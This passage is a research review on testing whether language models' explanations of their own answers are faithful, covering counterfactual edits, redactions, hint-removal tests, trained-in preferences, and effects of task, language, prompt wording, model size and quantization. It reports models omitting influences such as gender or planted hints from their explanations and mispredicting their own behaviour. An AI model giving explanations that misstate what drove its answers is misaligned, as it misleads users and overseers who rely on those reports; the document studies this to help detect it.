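In *Self-Interpretability*, the researchers chose the influences themselves, so they didn't have to guess them. They invented preferences for 100 characters, each of whom always chose between two options of the same kind, such as two condos for Macbeth. The options differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height for condos, and each character had a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. The character preferred the option with the higher weighted total. If Macbeth's weight for ceiling height was −60, a high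 ceiling counted against a condo.

The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices per character, without showing them the weights. They then had each model make 5,000 new choices and used these to estimate the weights it was using. The estimated weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the training had mostly worked.

The researchers then showed each model two options in separate conversations and had it report how heavily it was weighting each attribute, without stating a choice. These conversations didn't include the model's earlier choices, so it couldn't infer the weights from them. The researchers averaged ten reports per character and compared them with the weights behind the model's choices. Before any training in self-report, the correlations were 0.54 and 0.50, as reported earlier. Training on examples of accurate reports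 raised them to 0.74 and 0.75 for characters who weren't in those examples.

The models could also describe preferences that nobody had trained into them. For 100 new characters, their reports correlated at 0.46 and 0.40 with the weights they used, again before any training in self-report. But this result is easier to explain, because a model that assumes most people like large condos can use that assumption both to choose and to report.

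*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) calls this the most carefully controlled positive result in its field, but leaves open how the models produced their reports. Training on Macbeth's choices may also have stored a fact such as "Macbeth dislikes high ceilings", which the model could retrieve without monitoring its own decision. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) examined the internals of similarly trained models. They found that accurate reports could emerge from long training on choices alone, and that the models that reported accurately used more similar internal components for choosing and reporting. This suggests that the reports and choices have a common basis, but that basis could still be a stored fact.

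The test's main limitation for finding omissions is that the prompt lists all five attributes and asks for a number for each, so a model can't leave one out, even if it gets the number wrong. The test therefore doesn't show whether models will mention an influence unprompted. In the nursing example, GPT-3.5 might have reported a large weight for gender if asked for one.

### Asking whether a hint mattered

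*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* uses an even more direct question. The researchers added a hint with a randomly chosen letter, such as "Hint: The answer is B", to multiple-choice exam questions and recorded the model's answer with and without it. Then they showed the model the question with the hint and asked whether removing the hint would change its answer, and what the new answer would be.

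Removing the hint changed the answer of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 929 of the 1,395 test questions (67%). Without training in this task, the model predicted a change only 8.6% of the time, so it could have caught at most about 13% of the real changes. It correctly predicted its answer without the hint in 10.3% of the cases where removing the hint changed the answer, compared with 96.4% of the cases where the answer stayed the same.

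Overall, 8.9% of predictions were fully correct, which is hard to reconcile with those figures. A model that nearly always predicts no change should be right on most of the third of questions where nothing changed. Whichever figures are right, the untrained model was very bad at recognising the hint's influence. After training on about 12,600 examples, the same model got 83.4% fully correct, so the task is possible.

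A weaker hint also affected Llama 3.1 8B's answers. It was a line giving the answer to "the previous, unrelated question", which should have been useless, but removing it changed 37% of the answers. Few people would think to look for an influence like this. The untrained Llama was no better than Qwen at predicting it.

These failures are worse than an ordinary omission in one respect, because the researchers pointed to the hint and asked only for a prediction about it. But the model also had to work out, without any written reasoning, what it would have answered to a different prompt, and models are generally bad at this. A larger or more recent model might do better.

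A model that can recognise an influence may still not report it. Cheah and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict which inserted words had changed their answers. The correlation between predicted and actual influence rose from near zero to over 0.66, but the models still struggled to mention the words they had learned to identify when asked to explain their answers.

### Choosing between the designs

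| | Altering concepts | Trained-in weights | Removing a hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per model | 14,900 to 17,200 replies for 30 questions, plus the helper model | Training on 5,000 examples, then 5,000 choices and 1,000 reports | Three short replies per question |
| Realism | Ordinary model and prompt, though some questions invite bias | Altered model, invented characters | Ordinary model, artificial hint |
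| What it can establish | Which influences its explanations omit | How closely reported weights match the ones it uses | Whether it can recognise one known influence |
| Main weakness | Misses influences that nobody lists | Cannot show what a model omits unprompted | Says little about natural influences |

Altering concepts is the best of the three designs for finding out what a deployed model leaves out of its explanations. It is the only one that tests the explanations users would read, and it works through an ordinary chat interface. Trained-in weights are better for studying whether accurate self-report is possible at all, because the options differ only in attributes that the researchers control. Hint removal is an easy first check. A model that fails it probably shouldn't be trusted to say which details it ignored, but passing it with an obvious hint is little evidence that the model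 would report the influence of gender or religion.

A tester with one particular worry can run a much smaller version of the first design. To check for gender bias, they could swap the genders in one pair of applications, collect 100 replies to each version, and count how many explanations mention gender. Chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 14 percentage points between the two versions. The 44-point shift in the nursing example is far larger, but detecting the shifts of 3 to 5 points that Arcuschin and colleagues found would take thousands of replies. Spreading the replies over many pairs of applications is better, because one pair can't show how the model treats others.

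## How results change with the task, the language and the prompt wording

A pass rate describes one kind of explanation from one model on one task. The kind of explanation that does best can change with the model. Madsen and colleagues found that, on film reviews, counterfactual edits did best for Llama 2, word lists for Mistral, and redactions for the 40-billion-parameter Falcon.

### Three explanations, four tasks, three models

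The four tasks were film reviews (IMDB), location puzzles (bAbI-1), stories with questions (MCTest) and entailment passages (RTE). Madsen and colleagues charted the pass rates and described the main patterns in words. The table is based on those descriptions, with a dash where they did not comment on a result.

| Explanation | Task | Llama 2 70B | Mistral 7B | Falcon 40B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | Reviews | High | High | Low |
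| Counterfactual | Puzzles | Low | Not consistently high | Low |
| Counterfactual | Stories | Low | Not consistently high | Low |
| Counterfactual | Passages | Low | Not consistently high | Low |
| Word list | Reviews | Low | High, far above the others | Low |
| Word list | Puzzles | High | – | – |
| Word list | Stories | Low | – | – |
| Word list | Passages | High | – | – |
| Redaction | Reviews | Low | – | High |
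| Redaction | Puzzles | High | – | Below Falcon 7B |
| Redaction | Stories | Low | – | High |
| Redaction | Passages | High | – | – |

Which of Llama 2's explanations passed depended on the task. On reviews, only its edits passed, while on the puzzles and passages its word lists and redactions passed and its edits failed. None of the three worked well on the stories. Testing only its edits on reviews would have made Llama 2 seem much better at explaining itself than it is.

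The comparison between models is less reliable than the comparison between tasks. Each rate covers only texts the model classified correctly, and accuracy was low on most of the tasks, so the models were tested on partly different texts. Without a random-word control, it's also unclear how much Falcon's good redaction results depended on which words it chose.

### Why the task matters so much

Redundancy in film reviews probably explains much of the pattern. Masking two telling words leaves others that show the reviewer's opinion, while an edit can succeed just by adding strong praise.

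Entailment differs because the answer depends on how the passage relates to a separate statement. In one of Madsen and colleagues' examples, the statement is that Microsoft's Hotmail has raised its storage capacity to 250MB. The passage must match on the company, the service and the amount to imply this. Llama 2 redacted "Hotmail", "250MB" and the names of three competitors, but left "Microsoft" and "storage capacity" visible. It then answered "unknown", explaining that the passage didn't identify the service or give the new capacity. Hiding any one of the necessary details could have been enough to produce this answer, so several different word lists could pass the test.

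This also makes the test easy to pass with a poor explanation. The competitors' names have no bearing on whether Hotmail raised its capacity, but Llama 2 got full credit for a redaction that included them. In one variant of the same example, Llama 2 cited the "several blank spaces" in the passage as a reason for its uncertainty, so the masks may have contributed to it.

Edits to entailment passages are harder to judge because "unknown" is also an option. If an edit removes the amount, the passage no longer implies the statement, so "no" is correct, but "unknown" is also a reasonable answer. A sensible edit could therefore fail to produce the intended answer. This may explain some of Llama 2's failures, though probably not all of them.

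The location puzzles should be the easiest of the four tasks. Madsen and colleagues note that only two words matter to a human reader, a person and a place. The larger Llama 2's word lists and redactions did well here, as expected. Its edits did badly, which is surprising because an edit only needs to change "office" to "hallway".

In the published example, Llama 2 made that change correctly. The new text said that Mary went back to the hallway, but Llama 2 got the second question wrong, still answering that she was in the office.

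A preference for one option would explain this. "Office" was option (b), and the same model also answered "office" after it had redacted that word. Discarding wrong answers doesn't remove the problem, because a model that favours (b) gets the original question right whenever (b) is correct. The question then stays in the sample, and the model fails when the edit makes (a) correct. Asking again with the options in a different order would reveal such a preference.

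The results on the stories are harder to explain. The stories are longer than the puzzles, so they may repeat the decisive fact or let a reader guess it from the rest of the plot. Masking would then fail for the same reason as in the reviews.

Randl and colleagues got clearer results on food recalls than on film reviews, which fits this account. But it doesn't explain why Mistral's word lists passed on the reviews when Llama 2's failed. The structure of a task affects how hard the test is, but models also perform differently on the same task.

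### What later work kept and what it overturned

All of these models date from 2023. Madsen and colleagues left out ChatGPT and GPT-4 because OpenAI updated them often, which would have made the results impossible to reproduce. They also worried that the licence terms could make them liable if an unfavourable result harmed the company. Their table therefore covers only a few early open models and is not a sound basis for choosing an explanation type for a current one.

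Later results contradict the finding that edits work only on film reviews. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues tested seven newer models on sentence pairs, a task much like the entailment passages, and six produced valid edits between 58% and 91% of the time. The datasets and prompts also differed, so the improvement may not be due entirely to better models. Kalyvas and colleagues also found that larger models' edits usually changed the models' own answers.

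The evidence that results depend on the task is much stronger. In Dehghanighobadi and colleagues' study, Llama 3.3 70B's edits mostly worked on film reviews but mostly failed on maths. Banerjee and colleagues found much higher comprehensiveness for Qwen2.5-7B on English sentence pairs than on English fact-checking. Each comparison used a single model, so differences between models can't be the cause.

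*Mind the Gap* supports the original warning against trusting these explanations in general. It found that edits did not always change the model's prediction, and that the words a model picked out were more like a guess at an explanation, based on its training data. It was more positive about edits as a way to understand a model's reasoning. This is reasonable, because a tester can discard edits that leave the prediction unchanged.

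In a forum post about their 2026 study, Mayne, Kang and colleagues argue that existing measures of faithfulness are unsuitable for frontier models. Their own measure, based on how well observers can predict a model's answers, is useful but measures something different from a redaction test. An explanation could help observers predict most answers and still name the wrong words for a particular one.

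### Other languages

Texts from different tasks differ in subject, length and structure. Translating the same texts keeps the content nearly constant, so a difference in pass rates is more likely to come from the language.

Brandl and Eberle's study includes such a comparison. Its latest version covers open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen3 families. The models judge film-review sentences, look for signs of forced labour in news articles and check claims about the climate. The film-review sentences also come in Danish and Italian.

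Brandl and Eberle concluded from the erasure results that the words the models named did matter to their correct answers. The method that traces an answer back through the network tended to pick out formatting and other structural parts of the prompt instead. Those parts may well influence the answer, but a reader learns little about the review from them. Agreement with the words people had marked depended heavily on text length and task complexity.

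Because the study translated only the sentiment task, it can't show whether language matters more when the answer depends on a relation or a single fact. It also tested only correct predictions, so it doesn't show whether the models can identify the words behind their mistakes in any of the three languages.

A tester who compares languages has to make the tests equally hard. "Love story" is one word in Danish, *kærlighedshistorie*, so a limit of five words can cover more of a Danish review than of an English one. Limiting the share of characters would be fairer. The tester also has to choose the language of the instructions, because asking about a Danish review in English tests something different from asking in Danish. It would be worth trying both before attributing a low pass rate to the language of the review.

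### Six wordings of each request

Madsen and colleagues tried six versions of each explanation prompt. They used three phrasings: one asked about the sentiment itself, one asked what "you" would classify it as, and one asked what "a human" would classify it as. For edits, they paired each phrasing with a named and an unnamed target. For word lists and redactions, they paired each phrasing with two masks, [REDACTED] and [REMOVED].

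Llama 2's pass rates and its accuracy on the original texts barely changed between these versions. The checks covered only the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, so the results don't show that Mistral or Falcon would be equally steady.

The explanations can also change while the pass rate stays the same. All six edits of the Ned Kelly review passed. But when the target was unnamed, asking what "a human" would say produced word swaps, while asking what "you" would say produced a rewrite. The rewrite is a much less informative explanation, but it counts the same toward the pass rate.

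The redactions of that review also varied. Llama 2 masked three words when the prompt was neutral and seven when it referred to "you" or "a human". With [REMOVED] as the mask, the "you" prompt again led it to mask only three. Every redaction left "awful" and "worst" visible and failed. The word list, however, was "awful" and "worst" all six times.

On the Mary puzzle, five of the six edits failed. Only the version that asked about "a human" and left the target unnamed passed. In that version, Llama 2 added a remark that a human would now probably answer "hallway". The remark stayed in the text for the final question, and Llama 2 answered "hallway". A similar remark stayed in the text in the neutral version, but Llama 2 responded by redacting the puzzle and answering "unknown". The one pass may therefore have come from a leaked answer, though a tester who saw only the scores might have credited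 the prompt wording.

Other studies suggest that rewording a request matters less than changing what it asks for. None of the 20 rewordings that Mayne and colleagues tried in 2025 got Llama 3.3 to write edits that were both valid and minimal. But in Dehghanighobadi and colleagues' study, asking for reasons before the edit sometimes sharply changed how often the edits were valid. A tester who tries only synonyms may conclude that a result is robust when another equally natural request would change it.

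### "You" and "a human"

Madsen and colleagues included the "you" wording because a model that can represent its own behaviour might use that knowledge to answer a question about itself. A question about what a human would say requires only knowledge of people, which a model can get from its training text. If the "you" wording produced more faithful explanations, that would be a sign that the model was reporting on itself.

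Changing the request made almost no difference for Llama 2. The simplest interpretation is that the model handled both requests the same way, by finding the words that would usually matter to a reader. The guess described in *Mind the Gap* would produce the same result.

However, this comparison was unlikely to detect self-knowledge. The researchers kept only the texts that Llama 2 had classified correctly, meaning that its answer matched the human label, so a good explanation of the human's answer would often be a good explanation of the model's answer as well. In the published examples, the wording of the classification question also changed along with the explanation request, so each explanation was checked against an answer to a matching question.

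A better test would use texts where the model's own answer differs from the one it predicts a human would give. For example, a model might call "so bad it's brilliant" positive but predict that a human would call it negative. The tester asks the model to explain its own answer (the "you" wording) and the predicted human answer, then checks both explanations against the model's own answer. If the "you" explanations pass more often, the model has distinguished its own behaviour from its idea of a typical reader. Madsen and colleagues' released code would make this easy to try, because it sets the wording of the classification question and of the explanation request separately.

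Even then, a null result wouldn't prove that the model lacks self-knowledge, since it might have that knowledge but not use it in response to the word "you". Mayne and colleagues found some evidence of self-knowledge in newer models by comparing their explanations with those of other models. This comparison doesn't depend on how a model interprets a pronoun.

### How many tasks and wordings a claim needs

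The number of tasks to test depends on how broad the claim is. An employer who wants to know whether a model can explain its decisions about résumés needs to test only that task, as long as the test uses real résumés and the questions staff will ask. The employer can't rely on good results from film reviews instead.

A general claim about a model's explanations needs testing on at least four different kinds of task: one where many words are each enough for the answer, as in a review; one where several details must match, as in entailment; one that depends on a single fact; and one that requires some calculation. One clear failure refutes the claim that the explanations are generally faithful, but success on all four supports it only for tasks of those kinds.

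Testing a model on several tasks also makes its failures easier to interpret. Madsen and colleagues argue that a model that does well on at least one dataset has probably understood the prompts, so its failures on other datasets are less likely to come from misunderstanding the request. This argument is only moderately strong, because the prompts differ between tasks.

Adding tasks can take little computing time. For the larger Llama 2, generating word lists for 25,000 reviews took a total of about 275 hours of computing time, while the other three tasks together took 10. At the same speed, 1,000 reviews would have taken 11 hours. Testing fewer reviews and more tasks would usually be a better use of the same computing time.

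A reasonable minimum is four prompt wordings: the main prompt, two paraphrases and one version that changes the procedure, such as by asking for reasons first. Each should be something a user might plausibly write. The tester should run all four on the same texts and report the lowest pass rate, the average pass rate and the share of texts that pass under every wording.

That last figure can differ sharply from the others. Suppose two wordings each pass on 40 of 100 reviews. If they pass on the same 40, changing the wording changes no verdicts. If only 15 reviews pass under both, changing the wording changes the verdict on 50 of the 100.

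With 250 texts for each of four tasks, four wordings and one kind of explanation, the test takes 9,000 replies: 1,000 original answers, 4,000 explanations and 4,000 repeat answers. This assumes that the classification question stays the same. Each pass rate would have a sampling error of about six percentage points either way, or somewhat more after exclusions. That is precise enough to detect a difference as large as the one between Llama 3.3's results on reviews and maths. A random-word control would add 4,000 replies and should take priority over a fifth wording.

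## How results change with model family, size and compression

Very small models rarely write edits that change their own answers, while models with tens of billions of parameters usually do. Most of the improvement comes at the small end of that range, and studies of larger models have found little or no further gain from size.

### Ten models, two tasks and three prompts

The most direct evidence comes from Kalyvas and colleagues, who tested four Llama 3 and six Qwen 2.5 models in September 2026. The models classified about 200 film reviews as positive or negative and answered "yes" or "no" to whether one sentence implies another, using pairs from the e-SNLI dataset. Each task has only two possible answers, so the share of edits that change the answer is also the edits' validity.

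The researchers requested the edit in three ways:

- Plain: the prompt gives the text and its label, and asks for minimal changes "so that the classifier would predict" the other label.
- Chat history: the request comes in the same conversation as the model's original answer.
- Rationale first: the model lists the words that caused the label, then changes as few of them as it can.

The table gives validity as a percentage.

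| Model | Reviews: plain | Reviews: history | Reviews: rationale | e-SNLI: plain | e-SNLI: history | e-SNLI: rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 3 | 6 | 4 | 22 | 26 | 11 |
| Llama 3B | 44 | 48 | 46 | 21 | 25 | 25 |
| Llama 8B | 80 | 96 | 93 | 65 | 61 | 64 |
| Llama 70B | 82 | 96 | 89 | 87 | 91 | 87 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 17 | 9 | 12 | 53 | 46 | 55 |
| Qwen 3B | 22 | 28 | 29 | 55 | 65 | 72 |
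| Qwen 7B | 65 | 75 | 81 | 80 | 87 | 85 |
| Qwen 14B | 81 | 86 | 74 | 84 | 92 | 84 |
| Qwen 32B | 92 | 93 | 82 | 95 | 96 | 90 |
| Qwen 72B | 94 | 85 | 83 | 94 | 95 | 92 |

Neither Llama nor Qwen is better on every task. With the plain prompt, Llama 8B beat Qwen 7B on reviews by 80% to 65%, but lost to it on e-SNLI by 65% to 80%. Among the 3B models, Llama was also better on reviews and Qwen on e-SNLI. A tester who compared one Llama with one Qwen on a single task could easily mistake a difference between families for an effect of size, or the reverse. Larger models aren't always better within a family either, since the smaller Falcon model beat the larger one at redacting location puzzles.

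Kalyvas and colleagues also checked whether the models edited the passages that people had marked as evidence for the label:

overlap = changes inside marked passages ÷ all changes

If people marked "dull" and "awful" in a review, and a model replaced both words but also changed "plot" to "story", two of its three changes would fall on marked words, giving an overlap of 2/3. Averaged over the three prompts, overlap on reviews rose from 0.33 for the smallest Llama to 0.50 for the largest, and from 0.30 to 0.59 for Qwen. On e-SNLI, it rose from 0.26 to 0.51 for Llama and from 0.34 to 0.50 for Qwen. Even the largest models made roughly half of their changes outside the marked passages. These low scores are hard to interpret without knowing how randomly placed changes would score, which would be about 0.3 if people had marked 30% of the text.

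### A trend that has to level off

Across all combinations of model, task and prompt, model size had a rank correlation of 0.87 with validity, 0.78 with overlap and only 0.32 with how much of the original text remained. Kalyvas and colleagues estimate that each doubling in size adds about 12 percentage points to validity (95% interval 9 to 15).

Going from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters takes about 6.1 doublings, so at 12 points per doubling the total gain would be about 74 points. The Llama models gained 85 points on reviews and 69 on e-SNLI, so the estimate is reasonable for the range as a whole. But the same rate can't continue for another doubling, because the largest Llama already averaged 89% on both tasks and 12 more points would take it to 101%.

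The levelling off starts well before that. These are the averages over the three prompts:

| Family and task | Validity from smallest to largest model |
|---|---|
| Llama, reviews | 4%, 46%, 90%, 89% |
| Llama, e-SNLI | 20%, 23%, 63%, 89% |
| Qwen, reviews | 12%, 26%, 74%, 80%, 89%, 87% |
| Qwen, e-SNLI | 51%, 64%, 84%, 87%, 94%, 94% |

On reviews, Llama improved by 86 points from 1B to 8B, but did not improve further from 8B to 70B. On e-SNLI, it was still improving between 8B and 70B. The size beyond which larger models stop improving therefore depends on the task, and perhaps on the model family.

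Kalyvas and colleagues also fitted a curve that can't pass 100%, in which each doubling in size doubles the odds of a valid edit. A model at 50% would go to 67%, then 80%, then 89%. This is more realistic, but it still overestimates the larger Llamas on reviews. The 8B model's odds were 9 to 1 (90%), so the curve predicts about 79 to 1 (99%) at 70B, but the actual figure was 89%. The 12-point estimate averages a steep climb and a plateau, so it is little help in predicting the gain from replacing a 70-billion-parameter model with a bigger one.

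### What the prompt changed

Keeping the chat history gave the highest validity in 12 of the 20 combinations of model and task, and tied for highest in one more. Validity averaged 65% with the chat history, 63% when the model was asked for a rationale first, and 62% with the plain prompt. Kalyvas and colleagues write that asking for a rationale first lowers faithfulness, which is true relative to the chat history but not to the plain prompt. The rationale beat the plain prompt in 11 of the 20 combinations, though it lowered validity for the three largest Qwen models on both tasks.

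The rationale prompt also produced the smallest edits in 15 of 20 combinations and the highest overlap with human evidence in 15 of 20. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that the prompt makes explanations look better without making them reflect the model's decision more accurately.

Smaller edits seem at least as likely an explanation for the drop in validity. On reviews, Qwen 72B changed about 22% of the text with the plain prompt and 11% with the rationale prompt, while its validity fell from 94% to 83%. A smaller edit is less likely to change the answer even if it targets the right words. This looks like a mild form of the trade-off between validity and minimality that appears with tabular data. Comparing only edits of similar size would show whether the rationale itself lowered validity.

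### Why other studies found little gain from size

In 2025, Mayne and colleagues found no clear link between a model's general ability and its success at making minimal edits, and no benefit from written-out reasoning. Their study differs from that of Kalyvas and colleagues in at least three ways that could matter: it used larger models, used tables instead of free text, and checked each edit against the smallest one possible.

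The range of sizes probably explains most of the disagreement. Their smallest model had 27 billion parameters, and by that size free-text explanations have mostly stopped improving. The 2026 study by Mayne and colleagues also covers smaller models, and its scores rise with size and then level off. Qwen 3's explanations removed 11% of observers' prediction errors at 0.6 billion parameters, 29% at 8 billion, 34% at 14 billion and 36% at 32 billion. Gemma 3 went from 18% at 1 billion to 37% at 4 billion, then stayed at about 34%. The commercial models showed no trend, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 28%, below the cheaper Sonnet 4.5 at 34%. More reasoning helped Sonnet 4.5 slightly and did not help GPT-5.2.

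That study also used tables, so tables don't prevent a size trend. Free text doesn't guarantee one either. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (Wang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 7 billion parameters or more. Between the 7B and 72B Qwen models, validity rose from 88% to 94% on film reviews, but fell from 65% to 61% on e-SNLI and from 35% to 29% on sorting news articles by topic.

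The e-SNLI result is hard to reconcile with the clear gains Kalyvas and colleagues found over the same range of model sizes. Wang and colleagues used the original three answers of e-SNLI instead of two, and they always extracted keywords before requesting the edit. Either difference could explain the discrepancy.

The demand for the smallest possible edit explains why even the best models did badly in the 2025 study. Kalyvas and colleagues also ask for minimal changes in their prompts, but an edit can pass without being minimal. Larger models may be no better than smaller ones, at any scale, at finding the exact point where the label changes. Testing models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on the complete tables, with and without the demand for minimality, would settle this, but apparently nobody has done so.

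The broadest study of size, *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025), supports a steadier trend. It tested 75 models from 13 families, including 68 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Like Cheah and colleagues, Siegel and colleagues inserted words into questions and compared each word's influence on the answer with whether the explanation mentioned it. Larger models did better on this comparison within each family.

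Large models still failed in individual cases. Qwen2.5-72B was 99.8% sure that a text left open whether an older man was outdoors. When the researchers changed "the building" to "the greyish building", it became 94% sure that he was outdoors. It explained its new answer by saying that he was sweeping the ground, a detail that was also in the original text.

Siegel and colleagues warn that their tasks test common sense, where a plausible explanation from an accurate model is likely to be faithful too. A larger model may score better because it uses the evidence people use and gives the explanations people give. The trend might not hold for decisions that a model has been trained not to disclose.

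### Self-knowledge or editing skill

Larger models' edits may work more often because the models have better self-knowledge, or only because they write better. To produce a valid edit, a model has to anticipate how it would classify the edited text, which is self-knowledge. It also has to classify texts sensibly and write a version that clearly means something different, and neither of these is self-knowledge.

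The smallest models seem to have failed at something more basic. With the plain prompt, Llama 1B changed about half of the text in an average review, yet its label stayed the same 97% of the time. Either its edits made little sense or it gave nearly every review the same label. Larger models could avoid this problem without having any more self-knowledge.

The plain prompt refers to "the classifier" and doesn't identify the model as the classifier, so a model can succeed by writing an edit that would convince any competent reader. Average validity was less than 4 points higher with the chat history, which shows that the label was the model's own. Even that gain might come from the original instructions, which the history also includes.

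Testing each model size on the other's edits would help separate these abilities. On e-SNLI, Llama 8B's edits changed its own answers 63% of the time on average, and Llama 70B's did so 89% of the time. If the 70B model's edits also changed the 8B model's answers 89% of the time, the larger model's advantage would lie in its writing. If the 8B model's edits changed the 70B model's answers that often, the advantage would lie in how the larger model classifies. If each model's answers still changed most often in response to its own edits after allowing for both effects, that would suggest self-knowledge.

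Other kinds of test suggest that self-knowledge contributes a little. In the 2026 study, Mayne and colleagues replaced models' explanations with those of models from other families that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations reduced observers' errors by 30% to 36%, depending on the family, and the substitutes reduced them by 28% to 33%. The models' own explanations were consistently better, by 2 to 4 points, but explanations from any capable model provided most of the benefit.

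Size may also matter indirectly. Atkinson and colleagues trained models to hold set preferences and then asked the models about them. In one series of models of different sizes, strong and accurate self-reports appeared only at 31 billion parameters. That suggests a size threshold, but in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, accuracy also depended on which layers the researchers trained. The model couldn't report its preferences accurately when they trained all of its layers, but its reports became much more accurate when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20. Evidently the model was big enough to report its preferences, and it had failed because of where training stored them.

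### The newest models tested

The newest models in published tests where models write edits to change their own answers appear to be GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, which are among the 18 models benchmarked in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, August 2026). The newest in tests that remove part of the input are GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, from a September 2026 study. Newer models have since replaced all five, and no published test of either kind seems to cover the replacements.

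The benchmark's nine tasks include writing an edit, identifying which part of a prompt would affect the model's output most if removed, and predicting whether a given change would alter its answer. Zeng and colleagues compare each score with that of a simple rule, such as always predicting the model's most common outcome. The comparison matters because a model whose answers rarely change could score 95% by always predicting "no change".

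The models beat the simple rules by a limited margin, and their ranking didn't match their general ability. At predicting whether a change would alter their answers, some smaller models beat the simple rule by more than several stronger ones did. In one example, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered 623 to a school maths problem, and both predicted that adding a short misleading statement wouldn't change their answer. When the statement was added, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten trials and Gemini did so in all ten.

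Claude Opus 4.7 made a similar mistake when predicting its own code. The researchers told it to introduce variables named "for_", "while_" and "range_", and it predicted that it would still write the function without loops, but all five of its attempts used a loop.

*I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim, September 2026) tested ten models that handle both text and pictures, including eight open ones with 2 to 35 billion parameters. In one task, a model named a film's genres from its plot summary, its poster or both. Given only one of these, it predicted what it would answer with both, and then received the missing one. In the median case, the added input changed the answer for 70% of films. Across all four tasks, the median predicted rate of change was at most 10%.

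Strict scoring partly explains the film figure, because adding a single genre counted as a change. The prompt also told models to repeat their answer if the missing input would add nothing. Removing that instruction for two open models raised the share of film answers they predicted would change from 10% to 32%. But answers changed more often than predicted in 78 of 80 combinations of model, task and missing input, and in the other two no answers changed.

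Javadov and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, as a sufficiency test. Given both inputs, the models said that for 14% of films neither would have been enough alone. When the researchers removed each input in turn, neither was enough alone for 38% of films.

### Compression to fewer bits

People who run open models themselves often use compressed versions. Quantization stores each of a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, in fewer bits, so that a large model fits on cheaper hardware. Wang and colleagues compared six models with versions compressed to 8 or 4 bits by three common methods: GPTQ, AWQ and bitsandbytes. These are the validity percentages for edits to film reviews:

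| Model | Uncompressed | bitsandbytes, 4-bit | bitsandbytes, 8-bit | GPTQ, 4-bit | GPTQ, 8-bit | AWQ, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 88 | 87 | 88 | 88 | 86 | 86 |
| Qwen 14B | 89 | 89 | 88 | 90 | 90 | 88 |
| Qwen 32B | 90 | 85 | 82 | 90 | 90 | 82 |
| Qwen 72B | 94 | 84 | 82 | 90 | 90 | 81 |
| Llama 8B | 85 | 87 | 82 | 76 | – | 88 |
| Llama 70B | 89 | 86 | 87 | 85 | – | 87 |

Wang and colleagues report that compression lowered the validity of edits by 1.5% on average, with larger drops in smaller models. Their detailed results don't support the claim about size. On reviews, Qwen 72B lost 10 to 13 points under three of the five settings, while Qwen 7B lost at most about 1.5. Averaged over reviews, e-SNLI and news, validity rose by about 1 point for the two smallest models and fell by 3 points for Qwen 72B and 1 point for Llama 70B. Overall, validity fell by only 0.4 points,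 because losses on reviews offset gains on news.

The size of the edits suggests that GPTQ did not protect the larger Qwen models, though their results seem to show that it did. Uncompressed, Qwen 72B changed about a fifth as many words or word pieces as the review contained. With GPTQ, it changed as many as the review contained, which amounts to writing a new review. Six of the eight GPTQ results for Qwen are also exactly 90.00%, so an error or a very small sample seems likely.

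Using fewer bits wasn't consistently worse. With bitsandbytes, the 4-bit versions of the two largest Qwen models did slightly better on reviews than the 8-bit versions. Most rates appear to be based on about 500 texts, so many of the differences are within the range expected by chance, but the largest losses for Qwen 72B are outside it.

A smaller test of word lists on e-SNLI fits the claim about size better. Compression lowered the pass rate by an average of 5 points for Qwen 7B and 4 for Llama 8B, compared with 3 for Qwen 72B and 2 for Llama 70B. GPTQ at 4 bits lowered Qwen 7B's pass rate by more than 8 points, while AWQ didn't lower it at all.

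Compression affected how trustworthy the edits seemed much more than it affected their validity. Forty-eight people rated edits to e-SNLI pairs for trustworthiness on a five-point scale. Uncompressed Qwen 72B scored 4.3, and its compressed versions scored between 2.9 and 3.4. The validity of its edits on that task was 61% without compression and 61% to 64% with it. The ratings alone would have suggested that compression made the explanations less faithful, but the validity test found no such loss.

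When computer memory is limited, people may have to choose between a large compressed model and a small uncompressed one. Wang and colleagues recommend the large one if faithfulness matters most. Their figures support this for word lists, where Qwen 72B compressed with AWQ passed 55% of the time and uncompressed Qwen 7B passed 36%. But for edits, the small model did better on all three tasks, by 88% to 81% on reviews, 65% to 64% on e-SNLI and 35% to 25% on news. It is safest to test the exact version people will use, with the kind of explanation they will ask for.

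## What to do when an explanation fails the test

Someone who relies on a model's explanations can use the test as a filter and show users only the explanations that pass. When an explanation fails, they can keep the model's answer and look for another explanation, or keep the explanation and have the model answer again using only the facts the explanation cited. Developers can also train a model to explain itself better, but most people who use a chatbot can't.

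### Asking again until an edit passes

*Mind the Gap*, the 2025 follow-up to the food-recall study by Randl and colleagues, covers three classification tasks and applies the first remedy to counterfactual edits. Because many edits failed, the researchers had each model write several candidates at high temperature, which makes its word choice more random, and checked each candidate by asking the model to classify it. They report that this resolves the problem of invalid edits. Without the randomness, a model would tend to return the same failed edit every time.

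The earlier study shows how large the problem could be. Randl and colleagues asked three small models for a version of each text that would "flip your assessment" while changing as few words as possible. The last column of this table is calculated from their results, as explained below.

| Model and task | Valid at the first attempt | Attempts for a 95% chance of a valid edit |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, food recalls | 11% | 26 |
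| Gemma 7B, food recalls | 41% | 6 |
| Llama 3 8B, food recalls | 29% | 9 |
| Gemma 2B, film reviews | 39% | 7 |
| Gemma 7B, film reviews | 95% | 1 |
| Llama 3 8B, film reviews | 94% | 2 |

*Mind the Gap* introduces a formula for estimating how many tries a valid edit will take. If every attempt is independent and has the same chance *p* of being valid, the calculation is short:

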